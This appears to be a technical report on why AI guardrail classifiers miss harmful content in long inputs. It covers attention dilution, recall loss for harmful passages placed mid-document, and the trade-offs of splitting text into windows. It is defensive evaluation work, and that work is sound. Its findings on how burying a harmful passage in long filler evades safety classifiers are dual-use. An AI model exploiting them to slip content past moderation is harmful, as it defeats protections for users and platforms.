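To see whether this happens inside guardrail models, Chen and colleagues examined six of them. They added up the attention from the last token before the model's verdict to the harmful sample. Averaged over all heads and layers, this share fell to between a third and a fifth of its original size as the text grew from 256 to 32,768 words, while the filler's share rose.

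In the example above, attention on the harmful passage falls from 87% to 3%, about one twenty-eighth of its starting level. It fell much less in the six models, and differences between heads are a likely reason. In each model, the 5% of heads that attended most to the harmful sample accounted for 28% to 52% of all the attention it received.

Chen and colleagues compared each guardrail model with the general-purpose model it was built from. Safety training had mostly strengthened attention heads that already picked out the relevant passage, and had not created new ones. Even so, at 32,768 words the top 5% of heads gave the harmful sample only 3% to 15% of their attention. PolyGuard gave it the most attention and also had the highest recall of the six models at that length. But Llama Guard 3 gave the sample more than twice as much attention as NemotronGuard V2 did and had lower recall, so attention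 alone doesn't determine recall.

The margin is the model's score for the answer "unsafe" minus its score for "safe", and the model answers "unsafe" when the margin is above zero. Suppose a short text gets scores of 4 and 1, for a margin of 3. If filler reduces the margin to 0.5, the verdict is still "unsafe", so the drop isn't visible from the verdict alone. A little more filler takes the margin to −0.5, and the verdict changes to "safe". In all six models, margins on harmful inputs were lower at 32,768 words than at 256, and in several models, many of the margins fell below zero.

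This could explain why PolyGuard did well up to 4,096 words and badly at 32,768. Liu found a similar threshold in the code-finding task, where one model's performance barely dropped until the share of attention on the relevant sentence fell to about 35%, and then it failed abruptly. Good results at one length are therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier will do on a text several times longer.

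When copies of the harmful sample replaced the filler, attention on harmful text rose with length and the margins mostly held steady, as dilution predicts. This result also suggests that much of the control's 18-point loss came from the seven models that Chen and colleagues did not examine in this way.

### What the interventions and correlations show

Chen and colleagues then changed what the six models could attend to, using harmful inputs of 8,192 to 32,768 words. With the full text visible, the models flagged 47.8% of the inputs. When the researchers left only the harmful sample and the model's instructions visible, the models flagged 70.2%. When they masked the sample and left an equal amount of random filler visible, the models flagged 24.0%.

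The first two figures show that the filler causes misses, since masking it recovers about 22 points. The third rules out the possibility that any shorter text would have helped. It also shows that the models flagged almost a quarter of these inputs without seeing anything harmful, so some of their correct detections with the full text visible may also have had nothing to do with the harmful content, which would inflate recall. If the masking left gaps like those Liu criticises, they may have lowered the 70.2%.

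A narrower intervention multiplied the attention from selected heads to the harmful sample. Doubling it raised recall by 1.5 points, and multiplying it by eight raised recall by 6.4 points. The same change to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect, so the selected heads contribute to detection, and Chen and colleagues base a repair on them. But restoring their attention recovers much less than masking the filler does, so the filler must also affect the verdict in other ways.

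The correlations are weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues calculated average attention, margin and recall for six models at eight lengths, for a total of 48 data points. After adjusting for length, they found correlations of 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall. They acknowledge that this does not strictly prove causation.

The 48 points are not independent, because each model supplies eight of them. A model with better training could have higher attention, larger margins and better recall at every length without any one of these causing the others. Adjusting for length doesn't remove such differences between models, and Chen and colleagues calculated their very small p-values as if the points were independent.

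### Finding harmful sentences in a list

A second experiment, using a different task, found dilution in general-purpose language models. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *On the Sensitivity of Instruction-tuned LLMs to Harmful Sentences in Long Inputs*, mixed harmful and harmless sentences into one numbered list and asked the models to identify the harmful ones by number. The sentences came from three datasets of hateful, offensive and toxic language. Harmful sentences made up between 1% and 50% of each list.

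The first version of the work tested Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, mainly on lists of 600 to 6,000 tokens. A revision replaced Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, covered lists of up to 30,000 tokens, and reported the same overall pattern.

To test dilution, Ghorbanpour and Fraser kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200 sentences. Recall fell in all three models, as did precision, the share of flagged sentences that really were harmful. The fall in recall is better evidence, because precision would fall as harmful sentences became rarer even if the model treated each sentence exactly as before, whereas recall would not.

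Recall also fell in longer lists when the share of harmful sentences stayed the same. Chen and colleagues found a similar loss in their repeated-sample control, though here a longer list also contains more harmful sentences for the model to write down.

Recall improved as the harmful share rose, but overall performance peaked at a share of about 25%. Above that, the models found more of the harmful sentences but also flagged more of the harmless ones. Ghorbanpour and Fraser's overall score gives harmful and harmless sentences equal importance, so the added false positives could cancel out the gain in recall.

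Longer inputs did have one apparent advantage, which was that the share of sentences the models flagged in long lists was much closer to the share that was harmful. When the models judged hate-speech sentences one at a time, half of which were harmful, Mistral flagged 76% and Llama 3 flagged a similar share. Mistral caught 93% of the harmful sentences this way, but it also flagged nearly 60% of the harmless ones. Qwen 2.5 gained less from long lists, since it flagged only 55% of the single sentences.

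A model can estimate the share of harmful sentences correctly while flagging some of the wrong ones. If 10 sentences in a list of 100 are harmful and a model flags 10, its estimate is perfect even if only five of those are harmful and it has missed the other five. The two tests also used different instructions and answer formats, so length may not be the only reason for the improvement.

These results may understate how well a model would work in a moderation system that gives one verdict per document. A model that finds 10 of 20 harmful sentences has a recall of 50%, but finding one would be enough to flag the document. Sentence-level recall is a closer match for document-level detection when a document has only one or two harmful sentences, which is also when dilution is greatest.

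### Artificial mixtures and real documents

Both experiments use texts that nobody would write. A harmful request in the middle of unrelated encyclopaedia articles may be easier to notice than one in a coherent document because it stands out, or harder because nothing around it hints at the subject. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on synthetic samples, and Ghorbanpour and Fraser make the same point about their lists.

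Chen and colleagues repeated their test with three other kinds of filler, using 800 of the original samples and the same six models. The new fillers were real conversations with chatbots, code in many programming languages from a public collection, and Chinese text from Wikipedia.

| Filler | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 2,048 words | Recall, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 68.7% | 44.0% | 27.3% |
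| Code | 83.7% | 66.0% | 49.0% |
| Chinese | 71.7% | 51.0% | 38.7% |

Recall fell by 33 to 41 points across the fillers, so the effect is not limited to English encyclopaedia text. The differences between fillers are less certain, because the balanced design leaves only about 50 harmful samples at each length. With that caveat, harmful text was easiest to detect among code, where it looks least like its surroundings, and hardest among conversations, which many chatbot companies need to moderate.

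These tests answer the objection that Wikipedia is unusual, but the mixtures are still artificial because the researchers inserted a finished sample into text by someone else. The related filler comes closest to a document on a single subject, and it improved recall by less than five points.

The larger uncertainty is how harmful content is distributed in real long documents. If it runs through the whole text, as in the long harmful prompts that Ronchetti examined, the repeated-sample control is the closer comparison, and average recall in that control was still 67.5% at 32,768 words. If it is confined to one paragraph, the 25.1% recall with harmless filler is the closer comparison. A company could estimate which case applies by having moderators mark the harmful passages in a sample of its long documents and measuring how much of the text they make up.

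It would also have to decide when a short passage makes a whole document harmful. Chen and colleagues label the full input according to the sample inside it, even when the sample is a single sentence among 32,768 words. That makes sense for a chatbot prompt, because the chatbot might follow one harmful instruction wherever it appears. But "safe" could be the correct label for a news archive in which one article quotes a threat.

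## Does it matter where in the text the harmful part stands?

When a classifier truncates its input, a harmful paragraph beyond the cut has no effect on the score. Even when they read the whole text, most guardrail models miss harmful passages in the middle of long prompts far more often than those at the start or end.

### Five positions, eight lengths

Chen and colleagues put each harmful sample at the start of the harmless filler, a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through it, or at the end. Average recall was higher at the two ends than at the three middle points. On prompts, this gap grew from 6.7 percentage points at 256 words to 30.9 at 16,384 words. On chatbot replies, it grew from 0.1 to 17.9 points over the same range.

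The gaps at 256 words could be due to chance. Each sample appears at only one position, so comparing positions also means comparing different samples. If the samples were spread evenly, each position had about 150 harmful prompts and 70 harmful replies at each length. With so few samples, a 6.7-point gap is weak evidence that position matters, but chance can't explain a 31-point gap.

Average recall at 16,384 words was 31% across all positions. If the five positions were equally common, that implies recall of roughly 20% in the middle and nearly 50% at the ends. Harmful passages in real documents are seldom at the very start or end, so the overall figure is probably too optimistic. The size of the overestimate depends on how far into the text the higher recall at the ends extends, which a test of five positions can't show.

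At 32,768 words, the end of a prompt lost much of its advantage. Recall there fell from 55.5% to 31.3%, and the gap for prompts and replies together narrowed from 24.4 points to 17.1. Unreadable verdicts were common at this length, so Chen and colleagues excluded it when they compared position effects across individual models. Input limits may also have contributed, because texts this long usually exceed WildGuard's limit, and the end is the first part to fall outside it.

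### Why prompts and replies differ

In replies, recall was highest at every length when the harmful part was at the start, and about equally low when it was in the middle or at the end. The 17.9-point gap understates the advantage of the start because it averages recall at the start and the end. If recall at the end is no better than in the middle, recall at the start must be about 36 points higher than in the middle.

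Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to chat templates, the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. They suggest that a guardrail model checking a prompt uses both ends of the user's turn to locate the instructions. This would fit how many people write prompts, with a request before or after a pasted document. When checking a reply, the model would rely mainly on the opening, which often shows whether the chatbot is refusing or complying.

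They did not test this explanation by changing the templates. But their results count against a simpler one, that guardrail models give more weight to whatever text comes just before the verdict. If that were the whole cause, the end of a reply would have the same advantage as the end of a prompt.

### Models with little position effect

At 8,192 and 16,384 words, the gap in recall between harmful text at the ends and in the middle was 44.1 points for NemotronReasoning, 38.0 for GuardReasoner and 37.6 for YuFeng-XGuard. Position had little effect on GPT-OSS-Safeguard and PolyGuard, which had the best recall on long inputs. WildGuard and Google's ShieldGemma also had almost no gap, but only because they missed nearly all harmful text, wherever it stood.

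The base model doesn't fully determine the effect of position. YuFeng-XGuard and Qwen3Guard are both built on Qwen3-8B, but Chen and colleagues put only YuFeng-XGuard in the group that has the most trouble with harmful text in the middle.

### The beginning, middle and end of a list

Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) also tested position in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, the first version of their work on lists of sentences. Each list had 1,500 tokens, or about 50 sentences, and a quarter of the text was harmful. They put the harmful sentences in the first, middle or last third of the list, or spread them throughout, and ran each setting 128 times.

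The models generally found harmful sentences most often when they were in the first third of the list and least often when they were in the last third. When the harmful sentences were spread throughout the list, results were close to the average of the three positions. The paper gives these results in charts without exact values, so the order of the positions is clearer than the size of the differences.

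Mistral was an exception, doing slightly better when the toxic and offensive sentences were in the middle of the list than when they were at the beginning. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that this is due to sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend only to a limited number of earlier ones. This is doubtful, because a sliding window has no effect on a text shorter than the window, and the first Mistral 7B had a window of 4,096 tokens, well over the length of these lists.

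The paper's introduction also says that in longer inputs, the middle sometimes did about as well as the beginning. But the position test it describes covers only 1,500 tokens, so the test offers little support for that statement.

The end was the worst position in Ghorbanpour and Fraser's test, although it was one of the best for prompts in Chen and colleagues' test. The tasks may explain the difference. Ghorbanpour and Fraser asked models to list the numbers of all the harmful sentences in ascending order, so a model that stops its answer too early will mostly miss sentences near the end. A guardrail model gives a single verdict, so it can't fail in this way.

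### "Lost in the middle"

In 2023, researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and the company Samaya AI found that language models retrieved information better from the beginning or end of an input than from the middle. The Decoder, an AI news site, compared this to people's tendency to remember the beginning and end of what they read or hear.

Later studies disagreed about whether the effect was general. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, suggest that the effect depends on how much of the input limit a text uses. They tested six models with limits from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, hiding a few relevant sentences at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text. Accuracy in the middle was furthest below accuracy at both ends when the text took up no more than half of the limit. Beyond that, accuracy at the start fell to the level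 of the middle or below, while accuracy at the end held up.

In Chen and colleagues' test, placing the harmful part at the end no longer gave an advantage in the longest prompts. A nearly full input limit is therefore unlikely to explain that drop. Unreadable verdicts or text beyond the limit are more likely explanations.

Position may affect newer models less. *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (2025) tested nine commercial and open models and found that most were more robust to "lost in the middle", although the distance between relevant pieces still affected their results. Guardrail models are usually much smaller than leading chatbots, so they may not have improved as much.

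### How a model's design favours the ends

Most guardrail models use causal attention, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. This favours early tokens, and the advantage grows with each layer, or round of processing. The first token can influence the last one directly and through every token in between, while later tokens have fewer routes to it.

Suppose a text has four tokens, and each divides its attention equally among itself and all earlier tokens. The table shows how much each token contributes to the last token's final state, which a guardrail model would use to classify the text.

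| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, attention only | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two layers, attention only | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Three layers, attention only | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Two layers with residual connections | 26% | 19% | 16% | 39% |
| Three layers with residual connections | 38% | 22% | 16% | 24% |

Residual connections carry each token's existing content into the next layer, along with the content that attention brings in. The last two rows assume an equal mix of the two. Under that assumption, the last token keeps much of its own influence, and the position with the least influence is between the first and last tokens.

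Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove under certain assumptions that in an attention-only model, all the influence moves to the first token as layers are added. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, adds residual connections and derives a U-shaped influence curve that exists before any training.

Position encoding, the part of a model that represents token order, also matters. Common types reduce attention to distant tokens, which favours the end of the text. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) combine causal attention, residual connections and position encoding in one theory. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average mismatch between the theory's predictions and the measured influence of tokens was 85% smaller than with the attention-only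 theory.

This is good evidence about influence, which is different from recall. The theory applies equally to prompts and replies, so it can't explain why only prompts had an advantage at the end.

### What training adds

Wu and colleagues also trained small networks to find the matching item in a list of eight. When the match was equally likely to be in any position, deeper networks favoured the start more strongly, but no U-shape appeared. A U-shape did appear when the match was always first or last in the training data and the network had position encoding.

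The kind of task also matters. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) describes models trained from scratch on two memory tasks. Models trained to recall a whole list did so almost perfectly, while those trained to recall only the latest items did better near the end. Training on both tasks together produced the weakness in the middle.

Chowdhury's U-shape exists before training, while Wu and colleagues saw one only after training on certain data. These results are compatible, because training can strengthen or offset a tendency that the model's design creates. Chowdhury does not claim that the bias cannot be overcome.

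Guardrail models may inherit much of their position bias from the language models they are built on. Their safety training uses mostly short texts, from which they learn little about how to treat the middle of a long one. Training them on long texts with harmful passages at many positions would directly test whether developers can remove the bias.

### Text encoders

Some classifiers use a text encoder to turn a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then classify the embedding. Many encoders, including BERT, let tokens attend in both directions, so any position bias they have can't come from causal attention.

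*An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) compared the embedding of a full text with the embeddings of its beginning, middle and end. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the similarities on one dataset were 0.87 for the beginning, 0.75 for the middle and 0.73 for the end. On another, they were 0.90, 0.74 and 0.78.

These figures don't prove bias, because many texts open with a summary. An accurate embedding of a news article should resemble its first paragraph. Making the same change at different positions is a better test. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) cites research that did this and found that changes at the start affected encoders' embeddings more than the same changes in the middle or at the end.

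Truncation of training texts may partly explain why an encoder gives more weight to early passages, even when it reads the whole input. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) reviews several proposed causes, including training methods, the habit of putting important information first, and truncation during data preparation. If developers cut the ends off long training texts, the encoder has little chance to learn that later passages matter.

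### Does position matter without dilution?

The gap in Chen and colleagues' test grew with length, possibly because position matters only when the harmful part is already diluted. Their design can't establish this, because adding filler both dilutes the harmful part and widens the range of places it can appear.

In a 256-word text, a 150-word sample covers words 1 to 150 if placed at the start and words 107 to 256 if placed at the end. These ranges overlap by 44 words, so position can hardly have a large effect. In a 16,384-word text, the same two positions are more than 16,000 words apart. The repeated-sample control doesn't test position, because harmful text fills the whole input.

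Position can matter even when the harmful text is not heavily diluted. A quarter of the sentences in each of Ghorbanpour and Fraser's lists were harmful, and when these were all in one third of the list, they made up about three-quarters of that third. Position still affected recall, though perhaps partly because of how the models had to list their answers.

Bianchi, Koretsky and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Haystack*, provide the closest evidence that position and dilution interact. They placed a passage containing the answer to a question among related documents, and varied the passage's size and position while keeping the amount of other text fixed. These are the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash on biomedical questions:

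| Passage containing the answer | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 94% | 33% |
| Large | 84% | 65% |

Performance was better with the small passage than with the large one at the start of the text, but much worse near the end. Small passages were also more sensitive to position across seven models and three sets of questions.

Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the size of the passage from its share of the text. The larger passages also differed in content, because they contained extra explanation or supporting data. As in Liu's code-finding task, the wording of the question helps the model find the passage, and a guardrail model doesn't get that help.

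Position and dilution could also interact in their effect on recall even if position shifts the model's scores by the same amount in every text. Suppose that moving a passage to the middle always lowers the margin between the "unsafe" and "safe" scores by 1. In a short text with a margin of 3, the margin falls to 2 and the verdict stays "unsafe". In a diluted text with a margin of 0.5, it falls to −0.5 and the model misses the passage.

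### A test that would separate them

An evaluator would need to vary length, harmful share and position independently. Two lengths and two shares are enough to start with:

| Total length | Passage for a 1% share | Passage for a 10% share |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 words | 20 words | 200 words |
| 16,000 words | 160 words | 1,600 words |

The evaluator would put every passage at all five positions, for a total of 20 conditions, and record both the margin and the verdict. If moving a passage to the middle lowers the margin just as much at a 10% share as at 1%, the effect of position doesn't depend on dilution. If it lowers the margin only at 1%, position matters only when the passage is diluted. Comparing the two rows at the same share would show whether length changes the effect.

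It is hard to make a passage longer without changing its content. Repeating a 20-word request in one continuous block keeps the content the same but produces unnatural text, so the evaluator should also test naturally long passages and check that the results agree.

The test also needs harmless passages at the same positions. Chen and colleagues break down recall, but not false positives, by position. If a guardrail model is simply more likely to flag anything that stands out at the start or end of a text, some of the higher recall there comes with more false positives.

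## Does splitting a long text into windows solve the problem?

Splitting a long text into windows can reduce truncation, dilution and position effects. Each window fits within the input limit, so the classifier reads the whole text. A 100-token harmful passage makes up 3% of a 3,000-token document but 20% of a 512-token window, and a passage in the middle of the document may fall near the start or end of its window. In tests, splitting catches more harmful passages but also flags more harmless documents, a problem that gets worse as documents get longer.

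### The method and its arithmetic

The usual method has four steps:

1. Choose a window length W and a stride S, both in tokens.
2. Start the first window at the first token, and start each later window S tokens after the previous one, until a window reaches the end of the text.
3. Run the classifier on each window separately.
4. Flag the text if the classifier flags any window.

The last step, the any-window rule, is the same as comparing the highest window score with the threshold.

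The first window covers W tokens, and each further window covers up to S new ones. For a text of L tokens that is longer than one window, the number of windows is therefore

N = ⌈(L − W) / S⌉ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding up.

Overlap keeps short passages from being split between windows. Because windows start every S tokens, the last window to start at or before the first token of a harmful passage starts at most S − 1 tokens before it. That leaves at least W − (S − 1) tokens of the window for the passage, so any passage of up to W − S + 1 tokens falls wholly inside one window. The table applies both formulas to the 3,000-token document, with windows of 512 tokens.

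| Stride | Windows | Longest passage certain to fit in one window | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (no overlap) | 6 | 1 | 3,000 |
| 384 | 8 | 129 | 3,896 |
| 256 | 11 | 257 | 5,560 |
| 128 | 21 | 385 | 10,680 |

If the windows don't overlap, a 100-token passage at a random position would cross a boundary about 17% of the time. One of the two windows would still contain at least half of the passage, so the classifier might detect it. With a stride of half a window, any passage of up to 257 tokens fits entirely within at least one window, but this nearly doubles the computation.

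*HaloGuard 1.0* gives the example of a 10,000-token input with windows of 4,096 tokens and a stride of 2,048. The formula gives ⌈5,904 / 2,048⌉ + 1 = 4 windows, and any passage of up to 2,049 tokens fits entirely inside at least one of them. With the shorter windows that the report also mentions, 1,024 tokens with a stride of 512, the same input needs 19 windows, and only passages of up to 513 tokens are guaranteed to fit inside one.

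The HaloGuard report describes this method and its drawbacks but does not measure its benefit. Most of its benchmark prompts are short enough to fit in one window, and 4,096 tokens is far longer than anything in the models' training data, so the models' accuracy on a full window is unknown.

### Chunked Detection

Chen and colleagues measured the benefit of splitting with a method called Chunked Detection, which cuts a text into non-overlapping windows of 64 to 512 words and applies the any-window rule. They tested it on six guardrail models, using the short samples in harmless filler from their dilution experiment.

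Their main measure was F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The false positive rate for unsplit texts in this table is the average of the six models' rates.

| Window size | F1, 256 words | F1, 4,096 words | F1, 32,768 words | False positive rate, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 82.7% | 59.8% | 40.2% | 15.8% |
| 64 words | 81.5% | 79.5% | 76.1% | 75.5% |
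| 128 words | 81.9% | 79.8% | 77.4% | 57.7% |
| 256 words | 81.7% | 79.4% | 78.1% | 45.4% |
| 512 words | 81.7% | 78.2% | 77.5% | 34.9% |

Splitting nearly doubled F1 on texts of 32,768 words. On 256-word texts, every split version scored about a point lower than the unsplit text. Windows of 256 and 512 words hold all of a 256-word text, so those runs should have matched the unsplit one. A one-point difference is therefore too small to interpret.

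The F1 scores make splitting look better than it would be in practice, because 58% of the test inputs at each length were harmful. A program that flagged every input would have 100% recall and 58% precision, for an F1 of 73%. The best result at 32,768 words is only five points higher, and it came with false alarms on 45% of the harmless texts.

Harmful documents are rare in most moderation systems. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 long documents are harmful. The F1 and false positive rate for 256-word windows imply a recall of roughly 85%, so the classifiers would catch about 85 of the harmful documents. The same six models averaged 29% recall on unsplit texts, which would catch about 29.

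| | Harmful documents caught | Harmless documents flagged | False alarms per harmful document caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 29 | about 1,570 | 54 |
| 256-word windows | about 85 | about 4,490 | 53 |

Splitting roughly triples both the number of harmful documents caught and the number of false alarms. That may be worthwhile for a company that can review every flagged document. Lowering the threshold for long unsplit texts might have a similar effect at less cost, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

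They did test a version that adjusts to each text. It first runs the guardrail model on the unsplit text and keeps any "unsafe" verdict. Otherwise it splits the text using the window size that gave the best F1 for that length, or leaves it unsplit if that worked best. This choice is made separately for prompts and replies. Averaged over all lengths, F1 rose from 64.9% to 82.0%, and the false positive rate rose from 16.9% to 29.4%. The models processed 1.4 times as many tokens as in a single run for texts of 256 words, and 2.9 times as many for texts of 32,768 words.

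This routed version was also tuned for F1 on a mostly harmful test set, which favors recall more than a typical service would want. A company could use the same design but choose the window size with the best recall at a false positive rate it can accept.

On two other sets of texts, both long chatbot replies, the routed version raised the false positive rate from 26.3% to 31.5% on one and lowered it from 24.9% to 23.7% on the other. The method keeps every "unsafe" verdict from the unsplit run, so the rate probably fell because shorter windows led some models to produce fewer unreadable verdicts, which count as errors.

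The benefit of splitting depends heavily on the model. Averaged over five test sets, the main score rose by 40 points for NemotronGuard V3 but only 1.8 for Qwen3Guard, and it fell slightly for PolyGuard, which already did well on fairly long texts. Two of the five sets contain only harmful prompts, so the averages understate the effect of false alarms.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found less benefit in *LongPIBench*, which tested prompt injection detectors on long papers, CVs, code reviews and emails. They also split each text and flagged the whole text if the detector flagged any segment. Smaller segments reduced misses but greatly increased false alarms, and larger segments did the reverse. No detector achieved a good balance at any segment size.

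### Why false alarms multiply

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags a harmless window with probability p, and its errors on different windows are independent. A harmless document of N windows passes only if every window passes, which has probability (1 − p)^N. The document's false positive rate is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

To hold this rate at a target α, the classifier needs a per-window rate of 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N).

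| Windows | Document's false positive rate if p = 1% | Per-window rate needed for 1% per document |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.25% |
| 11 | 10.5% | 0.091% |
| 85 | 57.4% | 0.012% |
| 398 | 98.2% | 0.0025% |

A classifier that seems accurate on short texts can wrongly flag more than half of all harmless documents that are split into 85 windows. To keep that share to 1%, it can raise only one false alarm in about 8,500 windows.

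The problem appears even with few windows. The smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flags 4.3% of harmless prompts on its English benchmarks. If that rate applied to each of the four windows in the 10,000-token example, the model would flag 16% of harmless documents of that length. *WAInjectBench* (2025) similarly estimates that a false positive rate of 2.48% per text segment becomes about 15.5% per webpage, given an average of 6.7 segments per page.

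These are calculations, but *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports measurements. The researchers built a small detector for one kind of prompt injection and ran it on harmless email text of different lengths. The detector reads 15-word windows with a stride of 5 and takes the highest score. The last column shows what the formula gives for a per-window rate of 2%, chosen here to fit the results.

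| Words | Windows | Harmless texts flagged | Formula, p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 18 | 30.6% | 30.5% |
| 250 | 48 | 58.4% | 62.1% |
| 500 | 98 | 85.6% | 86.2% |
| 1,000 | 198 | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100% | 100% |

The formula fits closely, although neighbouring windows share ten of their 15 words and so can't be independent. The overlap makes false alarms cluster, because one suspicious phrase can trigger two or three windows. But a text twice as long still has about twice as many places where a cluster can start, so the formula works with a lower effective false-alarm rate.

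### When windows make the same mistakes

Correlation across a whole document has a larger effect. Suppose that 10% of harmless documents are security manuals, in which the classifier flags 10% of windows, and that it never flags a window in the other 90%. The average per-window rate is still 1%. If each document has 85 windows, nearly every manual gets flagged and nothing else does, so the overall rate is 10% instead of 57%. The overall rate is lower, but the false positives all affect people who write or share security manuals.

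A document's false-alarm rate is lowest, at p, when all its windows pass or fail together. It is highest, at N × p (85% in this example), when false alarms never occur twice in the same document. A developer who sets the per-window rate to α / N will therefore always meet the target, whatever the correlation between windows. For 85 windows and a target of 1%, that per-window rate is 0.0118%, almost the same as the figure for independent windows. If the errors are strongly correlated, this is stricter than necessary and lowers recall somewhat.

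Chen and colleagues' results suggest that false alarms are strongly correlated across windows. With 64-word windows, the average false positive rate rose from 21.8% at 4 windows to 30.8% at 16, 64.2% at 256 and 75.5% at 512. If windows were independent, each added window would have the same chance of causing a false alarm, but the implied chance falls from about 1.0% per window between 4 and 16 windows to 0.15% between 256 and 512. Differences between the six models probably explain part of this fall, because a model that flags readily soon reaches a 100% false positive rate and can add no more false alarms.

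Even so, false alarms rose at every step. Chen and colleagues had screened the filler with guardrail models, but cutting it at different points apparently produced new false alarms.

### Setting a threshold for each length

A developer can offset the growth in false alarms by raising the threshold as the number of windows increases. This worked well for the detector in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, whose default threshold was too low for 2,000-word texts. With that threshold, it flagged all 500 harmless texts, but with one high enough to flag none of them, it still caught 96.8% of the harmful ones.

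A threshold set on short texts does not carry over to long ones. The researchers set a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless emails, which had a median length of 200 words. The same threshold flagged 46.0% of Wikipedia articles, with a median of 979 words, and 83.9% of government reports, with a median of 6,690. When they cut texts from every source to 100 words and set a threshold for that length, the rates ranged from 3.6% to 8.5%. Length therefore caused most of the difference, though subject and style may have contributed.

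Rates as low as 0.012% are also hard to measure. A developer would need about 85,000 harmless windows to see ten false alarms, and overlapping windows provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. In *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* (Shi, Zhang and Shi, 2026), a study of classifiers of human activity recordings, increasing the overlap produced nearly four times as many test windows but only 1.75 to 1.94 times as much statistical information. Measuring the false positive rate on whole documents, grouped by length, is simpler and automatically accounts for any correlation between windows.

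### A recall test that rewarded over-flagging

The developer opus-research found a more basic problem in its own classifier, which scores text for seven kinds of toxicity and for jailbreaking. Its model card, *Opus Moderation 2*, reports 99% recall on a benchmark of 200 jailbreak prompts. The benchmark included no harmless prompts, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

The developer later added 400 legitimate long prompts from the same forums as the real jailbreaks. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flagged 49.5% of them. Raising the threshold to 0.7 reduced this only to 42.8%, removing about 27 of 198 false alarms. This failure differs from the one in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* because many harmless prompts scored too high for a moderate change in the threshold to make much difference.

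According to the model card, blocking a document whenever any window is flagged makes the problem worse, and a document of 85 windows would almost always be blocked. If each window independently had a 49.5% chance of a false alarm, 98% of harmless six-window documents would be flagged. The actual rate per window could differ because the test measured whole prompts.

The developer calls this over-flagging of long harmless prompts, but the test can't show that length was the cause, because the added prompts came from the same forums as the jailbreaks and may resemble them in subject and style. Short harmless prompts from those forums would make a useful comparison. An evaluation needs harmless texts that match the harmful ones in both length and source.

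### What separate windows leave out

A classifier that scores each window separately can also miss harm that arises only when passages are read together. One page might name a private person, and another might give a home address and encourage readers to go there. With overlapping windows, some window is certain to contain both passages only if they and everything between them fit within W − S + 1 tokens, where W is the window length and S is the stride, both in tokens.

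This also casts doubt on the HaloGuard report's claim that a sliding window catches harmful requests spread across a long input. If each piece looks harmless by itself, the any-window rule has nothing to flag unless enough of the pieces fall within one window. This is more likely with windows of 4,096 tokens than with windows of 512, but the report includes no test of it.

Missing context can also cause false alarms. A news article may quote a threat, and a training manual for moderators may list slurs, but the sentences explaining why the material is there may be in another window. A classifier given only the quotation or the list might correctly flag that window under its rules and still misclassify the document.

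Detectors often fail at this distinction even when the context is available, and splitting the document can only make that context harder to find. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) reports a test on 2,386 harmless security documents that quote or discuss attacks. A simple classifier based on word patterns flagged 51.9% of them at its default threshold, and the smaller version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3%.

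Training can correct some of these errors. An earlier version of the opus-research classifier flagged a chatbot's refusal as a jailbreak because the refusal contained harmful vocabulary. After the developer added refusals and educational text labelled as safe to the training data, the false alarm rate on a small test of such phrases fell from 12.5% to zero. But this training only helps if the window contains the words that show the speaker is refusing or explaining.

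Larger windows contain more context and more of the pieces that need to be read together, but they also bring back dilution. In Chen and colleagues' test, increasing the window size from 64 to 512 words cut false alarms on 32,768-word texts by more than half. F1 was highest at 256 words and slightly lower at 512, probably because the models missed more of the harmful samples.

### Reading more text at once

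An encoder with a higher input limit can read related passages together. *Beyond Token Limits* (2025) describes several designs, including Longformer, which reads up to 4,096 tokens. According to *Classifying long legal documents using short random chunks* (2025), Longformer limits most of its attention to nearby tokens and applies some across the whole text. The paper adds that models of this kind still tend to use a lot of memory and time.

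Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, compared raising the input limit with splitting the text into windows. They tested Laya, a small encoder that answers multiple-choice questions about a text, such as how urgent a message is. The test is similar in form to one for a safety classifier, though Laya is not one. Khan and T placed a short text with a known answer inside filler, making each input 1,000 or 1,800 tokens long.

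| Method | Accuracy, released model | Accuracy, after more training on short texts |
|---|---|---|
| First 512 tokens only | 28% | 33% |
| Input limit raised to 2,048 tokens | 33% | 39% |
| Overlapping windows of 312 tokens | 40% | 46% |

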